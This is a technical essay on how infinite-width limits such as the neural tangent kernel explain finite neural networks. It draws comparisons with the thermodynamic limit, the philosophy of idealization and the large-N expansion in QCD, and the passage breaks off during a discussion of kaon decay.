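# Idealized limits as explanations in deep learning theory

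## What a limit result says about a neural network

Deep learning theory tries to explain mathematically how neural networks learn from data. Much of it studies networks that nobody could build, with infinitely many neurons, unlimited data, or infinitely small training steps. The equations for a real network are usually too complicated to solve, and taking one of these limits often simplifies them. Physicists have long used the same approach. For example, they derive the ideal gas law in the thermodynamic limit, where the number of particles and the volume go to infinity at a fixed density, and the law still describes a real, finite amount of gas well. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to argue that infinite limits can be similarly useful for neural networks.

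One of the best-known of these limits lets the number of neurons in each layer go to infinity. Its central object is the neural tangent kernel, or NTK. This limit is a good first example because the main calculation takes only a few lines, and because it leaves out something that most researchers think is essential to deep learning.

### Networks, width and gradient descent

A neural network is a function with many adjustable values, called parameters. The input is a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image, and it passes through a series of layers made up of neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers from the previous layer and applies a fixed nonlinear function $\sigma$ to the result. A common choice for $\sigma$ is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The weights in these sums make up most of the parameters.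 Layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers, and the numbers that a hidden layer produces for an input are called the network's representation of that input, or its features. The width $n$ is the number of neurons in a hidden layer, and the depth is the number of layers.

The simplest case has one hidden layer. Theorists often call it a two-layer network, because it has two sets of weights:

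$$f(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}} \sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i \, \sigma(w_i \cdot x)$$

Here $w_i$ is the list of weights going into neuron $i$, and $a_i$ is the single weight coming out of it. Training starts from random weights, for example independent draws from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Because the $n$ terms have random signs, they mostly cancel, and their sum has size about $\sqrt{n}$ rather than $n$. The multiplier $1/\sqrt{n}$ therefore keeps the initial output roughly the same size for any $n$.

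Gradient descent then adjusts the weights. Given $m$ training examples $(x_j, y_j)$, one measures the error with a loss such as

$$L = \frac{1}{2m} \sum_{j=1}^{m} \left(f(x_j) - y_j\right)^2$$

and computes the slope of $L$ with respect to every parameter. Each parameter moves a small step downhill, by the learning rate $\eta$ times its slope. Training repeats this many times.

Real networks are wide, though less so than their parameter counts suggest, since two neighbouring layers of width $n$ have about $n^2$ weights between them. "Width" can also refer to several things, including the size of a feedforward layer and the size of the residual stream, the vector that passes from one layer to the next in a language model (Atanasov, Bordelon and Pehlevan, *Infinite Limits of Neural Networks*, 2024). Llama-3.1-70B has 28,672 feedforward neurons in each of its 80 layers, according to *Modular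 Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026). The residual stream is narrower. The *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) gives its size as 4,096 in Solar Open, which has 102.6 billion parameters, and it is 7,168 in a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, according to the reference page *DeepSeek V4 Pro*.

### What it means to prove something "as width goes to infinity"

An infinite-width limit result concerns a sequence of ordinary finite networks of increasing width $n$, such as 100, 1,000 and 10,000. It shows that some quantity, such as the trained network's output on a given input, approaches a fixed value as $n$ grows. For any tolerance, the quantity in a wide enough network is within that tolerance of the fixed value, with probability close to one over the random initial weights. Similarly, the share of heads in $m$ fair coin tosses approaches one half as $m$ grows,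 with a typical deviation proportional to $1/\sqrt{m}$.

A limit result states what value some quantity approaches as a network's width $n$ grows. Often there is also a limit system, an infinite object that has the limiting values exactly, but using the theorem doesn't require believing that an infinite network exists. It does require a convergence rate, because convergence alone gives no information about any particular width. An error bound proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$ at least shows how fast the error shrinks, up to a constant that may be large.

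A limit result depends on what stays fixed and what changes as the network grows. In the standard NTK limit, the width $n$ grows while depth and the number of training examples stay fixed. The limit also depends on the parametrization, which is the rule for how the initial weights, layer multipliers and learning rate change with $n$. One choice is the multiplier $1/\sqrt{n}$ with a constant learning rate, and other choices lead to different infinite networks.

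### Linearization and the neural tangent kernel

Suppose that the parameters, written together as $\theta$, stay close to their initial values $\theta_0$. Then a first-order Taylor expansion describes the network well:

$$f_{\text{lin}}(x;\theta) = f(x;\theta_0) + \nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0) \cdot (\theta - \theta_0)$$

The linearized network is linear in the parameters but nonlinear in the input $x$, so it can fit curved functions. The gradients $\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)$ are fixed functions of $x$ that training can combine but not change.

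The NTK comes from asking how training on one example changes the output on another. A gradient step on a single example $x'$ with label $y'$ moves the parameters by $-\eta\,(f(x') - y')\,\nabla_\theta f(x')$. To first order, the output at $x$ therefore changes by

$$\Delta f(x) = -\eta\,(f(x') - y')\,K(x,x'), \qquad K(x,x') = \nabla_\theta f(x) \cdot \nabla_\theta f(x')$$

$K$ is the neural tangent kernel. When $K(x, x')$ is large, correcting an error at $x'$ has a large effect on the network's output at $x$. With many examples, the change at $x$ is the average of the changes from each example.

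Networks of any width have such a kernel if their activations are smooth enough, but in general it is awkward to use. Halverson (2026), in *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence*, lists three difficulties: the kernel contains a sum over all parameters, it varies with the random starting point, and it changes throughout training. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, proved that the last two disappear at infinite width under certain assumptions.

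### Why the kernel stays fixed

The two-layer network shows the reason. Its slopes with respect to the weights of neuron $i$ are

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial a_i} = \frac{\sigma(w_i \cdot x)}{\sqrt{n}}, \qquad \frac{\partial f}{\partial w_i} = \frac{a_i\,\sigma'(w_i \cdot x)\,x}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Both contain a factor of $1/\sqrt{n}$, so if the training errors and the learning rate are of order one, each weight changes by about $1/\sqrt{n}$.

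Each such movement changes the output by the movement times the slope, or about $1/\sqrt{n} \times 1/\sqrt{n} = 1/n$. The contributions of the $n$ neurons add up instead of cancelling, because gradient descent moves every weight in the direction that reduces the same errors. The total change is therefore of order one. At $n = 10{,}000$, a weight that starts at a size of about 1 moves by about 0.01, which shifts the output by about 0.0001. Ten thousand shifts of this size add up to about 1.

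The kernel behaves differently. Multiplying the slopes at two inputs gives

$$K(x,x') = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\sigma(w_i \cdot x)\,\sigma(w_i \cdot x') + a_i^2\,\sigma'(w_i \cdot x)\,\sigma'(w_i \cdot x')\,x \cdot x'\right]$$

This quantity is an average over neurons. Before training, its $n$ terms are independent draws from one distribution, so for large $n$ the average is close to its expected value, whatever the draw. During training each term changes by about $1/\sqrt{n}$, so the average changes by at most about that much. This argument does not apply to the output, because the output's sum over neurons is multiplied by $1/\sqrt{n}$ instead of $1/n$.

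Curvature leads to the same conclusion. Hanin (2026), in *Neural Networks*, considers the matrix of second derivatives of $f$ with respect to the parameters. For a two-layer network, this matrix splits into one block per neuron, each with magnitude about $1/\sqrt{n}$. The whole parameter vector travels a distance of order one, since the squared distance is a sum of $n$ terms of about $1/n$ each. The second-order term that linearization drops is therefore only about $1/\sqrt{n}$.

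Experiments agree with the counting. In *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models Under Gradient Descent*, Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019) trained networks of different widths, each with three hidden layers, on 128 images of handwritten digits for about 131,000 steps. The relative change in the input and output weights fell as $1/\sqrt{n}$. The kernel's change fell faster than the bound requires, at a rate closer to $1/n$. This may be because, to first order, the changes in the terms of the two-layer formula carry the random sign of $a_i$ and largely cancel. After 200 steps on a toy problem, Jacot and colleagues found that the kernel had visibly grown at $n = 500$ but had hardly moved at $n = 10{,}000$.

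The factor $1/\sqrt{n}$ is about 0.006 for a width of 28,672 and about 0.016 for a width of 4,096. The calculation holds for one parametrization, one range of learning rates and a fixed dataset. Large language models need not satisfy any of these conditions, so these values do not imply that their weights move by one per cent.

### What the limit gains and what it loses

Once the kernel is constant, training becomes solvable. For the squared loss and very small steps, the outputs obey a linear differential equation:

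$$\frac{df(x)}{dt} = -\frac{\eta}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} K(x,x_j)\,(f(x_j) - y_j)$$

The kernel values at all pairs of training examples form an $m \times m$ matrix. Errors along an eigenvector with eigenvalue $\lambda$ shrink as $e^{-\eta\lambda t/m}$, so the network fits some patterns in the data much sooner than others. If all eigenvalues are positive, every training error goes to zero. The final predictor is the one that kernel regression, a much older statistical method, gives with the kernel $K$, so one can compute it by inverting the matrix, without training a network.

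Training in which the kernel stays nearly fixed is called the kernel regime, or lazy training. *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (Chizat, Oyallon and Bach, 2018) introduced the second name and traced the effect to the scale of the model's output rather than to width itself. For example, under the mean-field scaling, which uses a multiplier of $1/n$ and a suitably larger learning rate, neurons keep moving appreciably at any width.

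The limit that makes the network solvable also eliminates change in its hidden layer. The input to neuron $i$ is $w_i \cdot x$, and since $w_i$ moves by about $1/\sqrt{n}$ during training, so does this input. At $n = 10{,}000$, training changes the hidden representation of an image by about one per cent from its random starting value. At infinite width, the representation does not change at all. Researchers disagree about the full definition of feature learning, but Simon and colleagues note that everyone requires hidden representations to change during training, so the infinite-width network does not learn features.

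The lower layer still contributes to learning. Jacot and colleagues point out that the individual activations in a hidden layer barely vary, but their collective variation matters. In the two-layer formula, the second term in the kernel comes from the input weights $w_i$ and does not shrink with width, so training those weights helps to fit the data. The weights make many tiny, coordinated movements, and no neuron comes to respond to anything new.

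Most theorists regard this as a serious loss. Hanin describes an ordinary trained network as a linear combination of basis functions, where training finds both the coefficients and the functions. In the kernel regime, training finds only the coefficients. Halverson calls the frozen kernel a "beautiful, tractable toy" and says it cannot be the crux of deep learning. In *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, Huang and Deng (2026) say that it gives sharp predictions for wide networks but applies in a regime where features change little. This raises the question of whether a limit with fixed representations can explain networks whose representations change.

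### Three uses of a limit

The answer depends on what one wants from the limit, and there are at least three possibilities.

A limit can be used to predict numbers, and the kernel limit has clearly succeeded at this on some small problems. Lee and colleagues trained 100 networks with hidden layers of width 8,192 on 128 examples, and the mean and spread of the outputs followed the infinite-width formulas throughout training. Jacot and colleagues trained on four points and found that the final outputs roughly agreed with the limit even at width 50. Lee and colleagues also found a match for a larger image network, with 1,024 channels per layer and 50,000 training images, but they compared it with its own linearization, which tests the limit less strongly than a comparison with the infinite-width kernel would. The predictions fail in other cases. For example, linearized networks often need far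 more training examples than real ones do, according to Simon and colleagues.

A limit can also explain a mechanism, but this requires the real network to behave as it does for the same reason as the limit system, not just to match it numerically. For example, gradient descent fits the training data even though the loss is a complicated surface on which it might get stuck. In the kernel regime, this happens because the kernel matrix starts with positive eigenvalues and hardly changes, so the loss keeps falling until the errors vanish. Hanin accepts that this sheds some light on real networks. It does not help explain which features a network learns from its data, because the limit system learns none.

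Finally, a limit may give later theory a simple starting point. Lee and colleagues hoped that infinitely wide networks would be a basis for understanding finite ones, and Simon and colleagues suggest that solvable cases can help researchers build a more general theory. A starting point can be useful without closely resembling the real system, but we can judge its usefulness only from the work that followed. Researchers can therefore value the kernel limit as an early step and still conclude, as Simon and colleagues do, that it is probably not the right infinite-width limit to study.

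Four checks help to decide which of these uses a given limit can support. The first is to name the behaviour the limit should describe and see whether the limit system has it. The second is to estimate the correction at the real width. The third is to find out whether the details the limit omits would change the answer. The fourth is to see whether depth, data and training time grow along with width in practice, because a limit in width alone may then be the wrong one.

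## Deciding what the limit is meant to describe

Philosophers of physics have debated the first check, whether the infinite system has the behaviour of interest, for more than twenty years. They have argued mostly about phase transitions, such as water boiling or a heated magnet losing its magnetism. The usual definition of a phase transition requires an abrupt change that only an infinite system can undergo, yet finite amounts of water boil. The debate is a useful model for neural networks because physicists understand both infinite and finite magnets in detail.

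### Why a finite magnet has no sharp transition

The Ising model is a simplified magnet. It has $N$ sites on a grid, and the spin $s_i$ at each site points either up ($+1$) or down ($-1$). Neighbouring spins that point the same way have lower energy. Without an outside magnetic field, the energy of an arrangement $s$ is

$$E(s) = -J \sum_{\text{neighbours } i,j} s_i s_j$$

where $J$ is a positive constant. At temperature $T$, each arrangement has a probability proportional to $e^{-E(s)/kT}$, where $k$ is Boltzmann's constant. Adding these factors over all arrangements gives the partition function $Z$, and its logarithm gives the free energy $F$:

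$$Z = \sum_s e^{-E(s)/kT}, \qquad F = -kT \ln Z$$

Differentiating $F$ gives the heat capacity and other measurable quantities. In thermodynamics, a phase transition is a point where $F$ is not smooth, for example because one of its derivatives jumps or becomes infinite.

A finite magnet has $2^N$ arrangements, so $Z$ is a finite sum. Every term in it is a smooth, positive function of temperature. The sum is therefore smooth and positive, and so its logarithm is smooth too. For example, four spins in a square have 16 arrangements. In two of them all four neighbouring pairs agree, in two others no pair agrees, and in the remaining twelve exactly half of the pairs agree. This gives

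$$Z = 2e^{4J/kT} + 12 + 2e^{-4J/kT}$$

which has no jump or kink at any positive temperature. The formula for a trillion spins is much longer but has the same form. Butterfield (2011), in *Less is Different*, accepts that this argument is not a rigorous theorem about all matter, but says that it holds under very general assumptions.

The thermodynamic limit avoids this problem. For a grid of spins, we let $N$ grow and track the free energy per site, $F/N$, because $F$ itself grows with $N$. A sequence of smooth functions can approach a function that is not smooth. In 1944 Lars Onsager solved the two-dimensional Ising model exactly in this limit. His solution has a transition at $kT \approx 2.27J$, where the heat capacity per site becomes infinite.

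The singularity comes from the zeros of $Z$, because $F$ can fail to be smooth only where $Z = 0$. If we write $u = e^{4J/kT}$, the formula for four spins is zero when $u^2 + 6u + 1 = 0$, which gives $u \approx -0.17$ or $u \approx -5.83$. These zeros have no physical effect, because $u$ is positive at every real temperature. Larger grids have more zeros, including complex ones, and some of them move towards the physical values as the grid grows. *Emergence and Reduction Combined in Phase Transitions* (Butterfield and Bouatta, 2011) explains the same effect in a gas, which Yang and Lee studied in 1952. There, the zeros can reach the physical values only in the limit of infinitely many particles.

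### How sharp a finite transition is

A finite magnet still changes steeply near the critical temperature $T_c$, and how steeply depends on its size. The relevant quantity is the correlation length, roughly the distance over which spins tend to agree beyond what the overall magnetization would explain. In the infinite magnet, it grows without bound near $T_c$, in proportion to $|T - T_c|^{-\nu}$ for a fixed exponent $\nu$. In a magnet of side $L$, correlations cannot extend further than $L$, so the magnet stops behaving like the infinite one when $|T - T_c|/T_c$ falls to about $L^{-1/\nu}$. Its heat capacity has a rounded peak instead of an infinite one. Lavis, Kühn and Frigg (2021), in *Becoming Large, Becoming Infinite*, reach the same rule through a more careful scaling argument.

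For the two-dimensional Ising model, $\nu = 1$, so the rounded range shrinks as $1/L$. If the constant of proportionality is about one, the rounding on a 10-by-10 grid covers about a tenth of the critical temperature, or 100 degrees for a magnet with $T_c = 1{,}000$ kelvin. On a 1,000-by-1,000 grid it covers about one degree. A film one millimetre wide, with atoms a quarter of a nanometre apart, has four million atoms along each side, so the rounding covers about 0.00025 degrees. In three dimensions $\nu$ is about 0.63, and for a block of $10^{23}$ atoms the rounded range is less than a trillionth of $T_c$.

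This explains why the transition in an ordinary magnet looks perfectly sharp. Researchers can observe the rounding in smaller systems. Lavis and colleagues note that it is prominent in computer simulations, where physicists routinely use it to infer how the infinite system would behave. They also note that experimenters have detected it in thin films, and that no experiment could prove that a real transition is perfectly sharp, because this would require infinite precision.

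A finite system can also resemble different infinite systems under different conditions. Butterfield gives the example of a thin film close to its critical temperature. The film behaves like an infinite three-dimensional magnet while the correlation length is much smaller than the film's thickness. It starts to behave like an infinite two-dimensional magnet once the two lengths are comparable, so neither infinite magnet is the correct limit at all temperatures.

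### Whether the explanation needs an infinite system

Physicists took some time to accept that statistical mechanics needs the infinite limit to produce a true singularity. Butterfield mentions that Hendrik Kramers put the matter to a vote at a meeting in 1937. In 2001 Craig Callender posed a philosophical puzzle by listing four statements that all seem true but contradict each other: real systems are finite, real systems have phase transitions, a phase transition occurs when the partition function has a singularity, and statistical mechanics describes phase transitions using the partition function.

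Robert Batterman argued in 2002 and 2005 that thermodynamics is right to represent phase transitions as singular and that statistical mechanics cannot capture them without the infinite limit. He accepted that real systems are finite, and himself called it a "manifestly outlandish proposal" that understanding them requires an infinite idealization. His main argument, as Lavis and colleagues quote it, is that behaviour at the limit is qualitatively different from behaviour as the limit is approached. If so, it makes no sense to say that a smooth function for a large finite system approximates the singular one.

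Callender instead rejected the third statement. He argued that people who insist on a singularity take thermodynamics too seriously, because the density of boiling water changes extremely steeply but does not jump. Tarun Menon and Callender later defended a similar position. Butterfield agrees with them, and says that the new behaviour already appears "before the limit" in a weaker form, which is the physically real one.

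Butterfield illustrates this with a sequence of functions:

$$g_N(x) = \begin{cases} -1 & x \le -1/N \\ Nx & -1/N \le x \le 1/N \\ +1 & x \ge 1/N \end{cases}$$

One can think of $x$ as the external magnetic field and $g_N$ as the magnetization of a cold magnet with $N$ spins. Every $g_N$ is continuous, but the limit jumps from $-1$ to $+1$ at $x = 0$. The functions still get very close to the limit. At $N = 1{,}000$, $g_N$ differs from it only where $x$ lies between $-0.001$ and $0.001$. The limit seems unrelated to the finite cases if one compares only a yes-or-no property, continuity, instead of the functions themselves.

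This seems to me a good answer to Batterman's argument about approximation, and Batterman has since softened his position. Butterfield quotes him as saying in 2010 that his earlier talk of genuine physical singularities was sloppy, and that it is better to speak of a qualitative change at a given scale. In 2017 Batterman argued that the renormalization group, which repeatedly averages out small-scale detail, still needs an infinite system, but Lavis and colleagues reply that its equations relate finite systems of different sizes. Butterfield agrees that one can deduce a strict singularity only by taking the limit. It is still disputed whether finite systems have any behaviour that only an infinite system can explain. The formulas for finite magnets count against the idea that they do, since these formulas give both the steepness of the transition and its rounding, while the infinite magnet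 has no rounding.

It is still not obvious when a finite system should count as having a phase transition. Paul Mainwood proposed that it has one if the corresponding infinite system has a singularity. Taken literally, this means that four spins in a square have a phase transition, so Butterfield suggests also requiring the system to be large or its free energy to change steeply enough. Lavis and colleagues object that physicists often do not know the infinite result in advance. Physicists usually calculate a peak for several system sizes, check whether it keeps growing with size, and use this to estimate where the infinite system's transition lies.

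In 2004, the philosopher John Earman proposed the more general principle that an effect is not genuine if it disappears when we remove the idealizations. *De-Idealizing De-Idealization* (Luo and Chua, 2026) quotes this principle in its discussion of idealized models. The perfectly sharp jump in a magnet fails Earman's test because it disappears for any finite number of spins, but the steep change passes. The principle is therefore hard to apply until we say exactly which effect we mean.

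Some physicists still argue that infinite systems are necessary. Wreszinski (2026), in *Dynamics of states of infinite quantum systems*, argues this for the second law of thermodynamics, which says that the entropy of an isolated system rises to a maximum. In an isolated finite quantum system, the standard entropy of the whole system stays constant, and the state keeps coming back close to earlier ones. In an infinite system, the state can settle permanently into one with a higher entropy per site. This mathematical difference is real, but a large finite system may take extremely long to return. Butterfield cites a definition attributed to Richard Feynman, in which equilibrium is the state after the fast changes have finished and before the slow ones have started. By that definition, a finite gas can reach equilibrium, although it won't stay there forever.

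### Limit values and limit systems

In *Approximation and Idealization*, John Norton (2011) distinguishes two ways of using a limit. He defines an approximation as an inexact description of the real system, and an idealization as a different system, real or imaginary, some of whose properties inexactly describe the real one. For example, when a stone falls through thin air, its speed after a short time $t$ is close to $gt$, where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. This formula is an approximation. A stone falling in a vacuum, which obeys the formula exactly, is an idealization.

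One can always turn an idealization into an approximation by keeping the formula and discarding the imaginary system. The reverse is not always possible, as Norton shows with the ratio of surface area to volume in three growing shapes.

A capsule is a cylinder with a half-sphere at each end. If its radius is 1 and the cylinder has length $a$, the ratio is

$$\frac{2\pi a + 4\pi}{\pi a + 4\pi/3}$$

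This ratio is about 2.12 at $a = 10$ and 2.01 at $a = 100$, and it approaches 2 as $a$ grows. In the limit, the capsule becomes an infinite cylinder, whose ratio is also 2. Here the limit value and the limit system agree, so one can use the infinite cylinder as an idealization of a long capsule.

A sphere of radius $r$ has a surface-area-to-volume ratio of $3/r$, which approaches 0 as the sphere grows. Zero is therefore a good approximation of the ratio for a very large sphere. But the ratios have this limit even though there is no infinite sphere with a ratio of 0, since all points on a sphere lie at the same finite distance from its centre.

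The most instructive shape is an ellipsoid that starts as a sphere of radius 1 and stretches in one direction until its half-length is $a$. Its volume is $4\pi a/3$. For large $a$, its sides are almost parallel to the long axis, so its area is close to

$$\int_{-a}^{a} 2\pi\sqrt{1 - x^2/a^2}\;dx = \pi^2 a$$

The ratio therefore approaches $3\pi/4$, or about 2.36. As $a$ goes to infinity, the ellipsoid also becomes an infinite cylinder of radius 1, but the cylinder's ratio is 2, which is 15 per cent too low. The ratios differ because the ellipsoid tapers, and its thinner parts have more surface for their volume. A long ellipsoid is almost exactly a cylinder near its middle, but the tapering parts make up the same share of its length however long it is. The infinite cylinder lacks these parts because they move infinitely far away as $a$ goes to infinity.

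Something similar happens in physics. Norton considers a row of equal masses joined by springs. A finite row at rest stays at rest. The equations also allow an infinite row at rest to start moving for no reason, with a disturbance that arrives from infinitely far away, so energy is not conserved. Physicists exclude such solutions by adding conditions, such as a bound on how far the masses can move, so that the infinite system behaves like the finite ones.

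Norton concludes that we can do without the infinite system, because it either agrees with the limit values and adds nothing, or disagrees with them and is misleading. I think he is right about evidence but undervalues convenience. The infinite system may be much easier to analyse, and we may discover some limit values only by studying it. Butterfield defends infinite limits on these practical grounds, as long as the results are accurate enough for the real system.

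Norton (2012), in *Infinite Idealizations*, gives another example that is close to the neural tangent kernel. Heat flowing from a hot body to a cooler one creates entropy, and the same amount of heat creates less when the temperature difference is smaller. Bodies at temperatures 10 and 9 exchange 100 units of heat in one unit of time and create 1.11 units of entropy. At temperatures 10 and 9.999, the same exchange takes 1,000 units of time and creates only 0.001 units of entropy. In the limit, the temperature difference and the entropy both go to zero, while the heat stays at 100. No process has these limit values, because no heat flows between bodies at the same temperature, even in an infinite time, though textbooks often describe them as the properties of a single ideal process, called a reversible one. The values are still excellent approximations for slow processes.

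### Removing an idealization

Norton's distinction leaves open how to find out whether an idealized result holds for a real system. Philosophers call this check de-idealization. Some critics object that it is impossible, because nobody has a complete description of any real system to compare the model with. Luo and Chua agree that nobody has one, but argue that it is enough to show that the model is close, in the respects that matter, to a more realistic model, which can contain idealizations of its own.

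The simplest method is to vary a parameter within one family of models. The ideal gas law, $PV = nRT$, assumes that molecules take up no space and do not attract each other. The van der Waals equation relaxes both assumptions:

$$\left(P + \frac{a n^2}{V^2}\right)(V - nb) = nRT$$

Here $a$ measures the attraction between molecules and $b$ the space they take up. Setting both to zero gives the ideal gas law, which is safe to use when the extra terms are small, at low pressure and high temperature. Luo and Chua put the thermodynamic limit in the same category, since a large finite number of particles is enough to account for phase transitions.

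Where no such parameter is available, one can compare the model with a more realistic model of a different type, or track whether its predictions get closer to measurements as researchers refine it. Luo and Chua illustrate the second method with the Ising model. For decades, most physicists thought it had little to do with real materials. It became more respectable in the 1960s, partly because of measurements of an exponent $\delta$, which describes how a gas responds to pressure at its critical temperature. The measured value was about 4.2, while older theories predicted 3 and the Ising model predicted about 5.2. This was weak evidence by itself, since the Ising prediction was off by 1.0 and the older one by 1.2. Stronger evidence came as later refinements and experiments improved the agreement.

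Sometimes nobody has yet found a way to remove the idealization. *Not Quite Killing It* (Chua, 2025) examines a common type of argument that black holes evaporate, in which a black hole must lose mass because it emits radiation and energy is conserved overall. But in general relativity, conservation of energy across a whole spacetime depends on special symmetries. Idealized black holes have these symmetries because, for example, they do not change over time, whereas an evaporating black hole does. According to Chua, the argument currently applies only to idealized black holes, because physicists do not yet have the suitable notion of approximate symmetry needed to extend it to realistic ones. Chua does not deny that black holes evaporate, and there are other arguments that they do.

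### Applying the check to neural networks

For a neural network, the first question is whether the claim is about the values that finite networks approach as they get wider or about an infinite network. If it is about an infinite network, the second is whether the property in question approaches its infinite-network value as finite networks get wider. The answers can differ between properties of the same network, as they do in the kernel limit.

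The simplest case is the trained network's output on a given input. With the dataset and training time fixed, the outputs of wider and wider networks approach those of the linear equation with the constant kernel $K$. The limit system is this equation, or the kernel regression it leads to, and its outputs are exactly the limiting ones. As with the capsule, one can therefore safely reason about the infinite system instead of the finite ones.

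The movement of the weights is more like the heat transfer. As the network gets wider, each weight's movement goes to zero but the change in the output does not. Both statements are good approximations for a wide network, but they cannot both describe an infinite network in which every weight stays exactly where it started, because that network would never learn. A less obvious mistake is to train the output weights but freeze the input weights, on the grounds that they do not move in the limit. This removes the second term from the two-layer network's kernel formula, so the model generally makes different predictions.

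The ability to fit any number of examples is a property that the infinite system has and no finite network has. Jacot and colleagues proved that, under their assumptions, the infinite-width kernel has only positive eigenvalues for any finite set of distinct inputs of length one, so the limit system can fit any labels on such inputs. A finite network with $p$ parameters cannot exactly fit most possible sets of real-valued labels once there are more than $p$ examples. These results are consistent because the limit theorem fixes the dataset before increasing the width. But inferring from the infinite network that a particular finite one can fit any dataset would be the same mistake as using the cylinder's ratio for the ellipsoid.

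Feature learning is the property that matters most, and it is more useful to ask how much training changes the hidden representations than whether it changes them at all. In the two-layer network, the change shrinks steadily with width, so very wide finite networks with this parametrization change their representations very little. Whether the representations change at all is the kind of yes-or-no property that made phase transitions look mysterious, since they change at every finite width but not at infinite width. By Earman's principle, the complete absence of feature learning is not a genuine effect in any of these finite networks.

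The kernel limit is more controversial than the thermodynamic limit because it leaves out feature learning, which many deep learning researchers want to explain. The infinite magnet still has the steep change that physicists want to explain, though in exaggerated form.

The method that Lavis and colleagues describe for magnets also works for networks. One can train networks of several widths, scaling everything else as the theorem requires, and measure the property at each width. If it moves towards the predicted limit as width increases, this supports using the limit as an approximation for wider networks of the same kind. A claim such as "wide networks do not learn features" is too vague to test, so the claim should give the size of the effect at a given width. For example, it could be that hidden representations change by about one per cent at width 10,000, with a specified parametrization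 and amount of training.

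## Estimating the correction at the real size

A quantity can approach its limit and still be far from it at the size a real system has. Physicists call the remaining gap the finite-size correction, and the second check is to estimate it. They often write a quantity $Q$ as a series in one over the system's size $N$:

$$Q(N) = Q_0 + \frac{Q_1}{N} + \frac{Q_2}{N^2} + \dots$$

The limit supplies only $Q_0$, the leading order. At $N = 1{,}000$, if $Q_0$ and $Q_1$ are about equal, the next term is a thousandth of $Q_0$. If $Q_1$ is 500 times larger than $Q_0$, the next term is half of $Q_0$. Estimating the correction therefore requires $Q_1$ as well as $N$. Particle physicists have tested how well such a series works in an unpromising case, where $N$ is 3.

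### The strong force with N colours

Quantum chromodynamics, or QCD, is the theory of the strong force, which binds quarks into protons, neutrons and other particles. Each quark has one of three "colours", a kind of charge, and the force acts through gluons, which each carry a colour and an anticolour. Physicists usually calculate a force's effects as a series in powers of its strength, the coupling $g$, and draw the terms as Feynman diagrams, in which lines stand for particles and junctions for interactions. This method fails inside a proton because $g$ is too large there.

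In 1974 Gerard 't Hooft proposed replacing the three colours of QCD with $N$ colours and expanding in $1/N$. The method came from statistical physics. Physics Today's *Quarks, atoms, and the 1/N expansion* traces it to a 1952 model by Berlin and Kac and credits 't Hooft with its first use in QCD.

Counting colours shows why a large $N$ helps. Physicists draw each gluon as a pair of lines, one for the colour and one for the anticolour. A closed line can have any of the $N$ colours, so it contributes a factor of $N$. Each three-gluon junction contributes a factor of $g$. If three gluons join two such junctions without crossing, the diagram has three closed colour lines and is proportional to $g^2N^3$. If the gluons cross, all the colour lines join into a single closed line, and the diagram is proportional to only $g^2N$.

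More complicated flat diagrams bring further factors of $g^2N$. If $g$ stayed fixed, these factors would grow without bound as $N$ increased, so 't Hooft shrank $g$ to keep $g^2N$ constant. This scaling plays the same role as the multiplier $1/\sqrt{n}$ in a neural network. All flat, or planar, gluon diagrams of this type are then proportional to $N^2$, however many junctions they have. According to *Theta dependence of SU(N) gauge theories* (2008), each nonplanar crossing multiplies a diagram's size by $1/N^2$, and each closed quark loop multiplies it by $1/N$. The reduction is smaller for quark loops because a quark has one colour line, while a gluon has two.

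At $N = 3$, the expected corrections are therefore about 1/9 without quark loops and about 1/3 with them. In the example with two junctions, the planar version contributes 27 colour combinations and the crossed one subtracts 3, so the exact answer is 24 and the leading-order result of 27 is 12.5 per cent too high.

Edward Witten extended the method in 1979 to baryons, the family that includes the proton. A baryon must have no net colour, so with $N$ colours it needs $N$ quarks, and its mass grows in proportion to $N$. Any two of its quarks attract each other only weakly, but each quark is attracted by all the others, so it moves in an average field much as an electron does in a large atom. Witten suggested that baryons are solitons, which are stable lumps in a field, because a soliton's mass is proportional to the inverse of the expansion parameter, which here is $1/N$.

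Later work gave a formula for baryons made of the two lightest kinds of quark, with spin $J$:

$$M = AN + B\,\frac{J(J+1)}{N}$$

The proton has spin 1/2 and a mass of about 939 MeV, and the Delta baryon has spin 3/2 and a mass of about 1,232 MeV. Setting $N = 3$ gives $A \approx 289$ MeV and $B \approx 293$ MeV. Two constants can always fit two masses, so the fit itself is no evidence for the formula. The near-equality of $A$ and $B$ is more telling, because the fit did not require it. The second term makes up 8 per cent of the proton's mass and 30 per cent of the Delta's, and these shares follow from the powers of $N$ and the spins without any unusually large coefficient.

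### What simulations found at several values of N

Nobody has solved the infinite-$N$ theory in four dimensions, so physicists cannot work out most of the coefficients on paper. Instead, they simulate the theory on a lattice, a grid that represents space and time, at several values of $N$ and see how the results change.

Lucini, in *The large N limit from the lattice*, did this without quarks for $N$ from 2 to 8. He calculated the masses of the lightest glueballs (particles made only of gluons) and the string tension (the energy per unit length of the field between two distant quarks). The string tension approached a smooth limit that depended only on $g^2N$. Adding quarks makes the test harder, because each quark loop can contain any of the $N_f$ kinds of quark in the simulation, and the expansion parameter is then closer to $N_f/N$. Romero-López, Donini and colleagues (2019), in *Meson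 interactions at large $N_c$ from Lattice QCD*, used four kinds of quark and $N$ from 3 to 6, so this ratio was as high as 4/3. They extracted the leading and next-order terms for mesons, which consist of a quark and an antiquark. *Kaon decays and other hadronic processes in lattice QCD* (2021) reports that large-$N$ predictions work reasonably well for the masses of mesons and for their decay constants, which help determine how fast they decay.

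The same expansion famously fails for the decay of a kaon, a type of meson, into two pions. The pions' combined isospin, a quantum number, is either 0 or 2. Experiments show that the decay's amplitude, the number whose square gives its rate, is about 22 times as large for isospin 0 as for isospin 2. The leading order in $1/N$ gives a ratio of $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.4.

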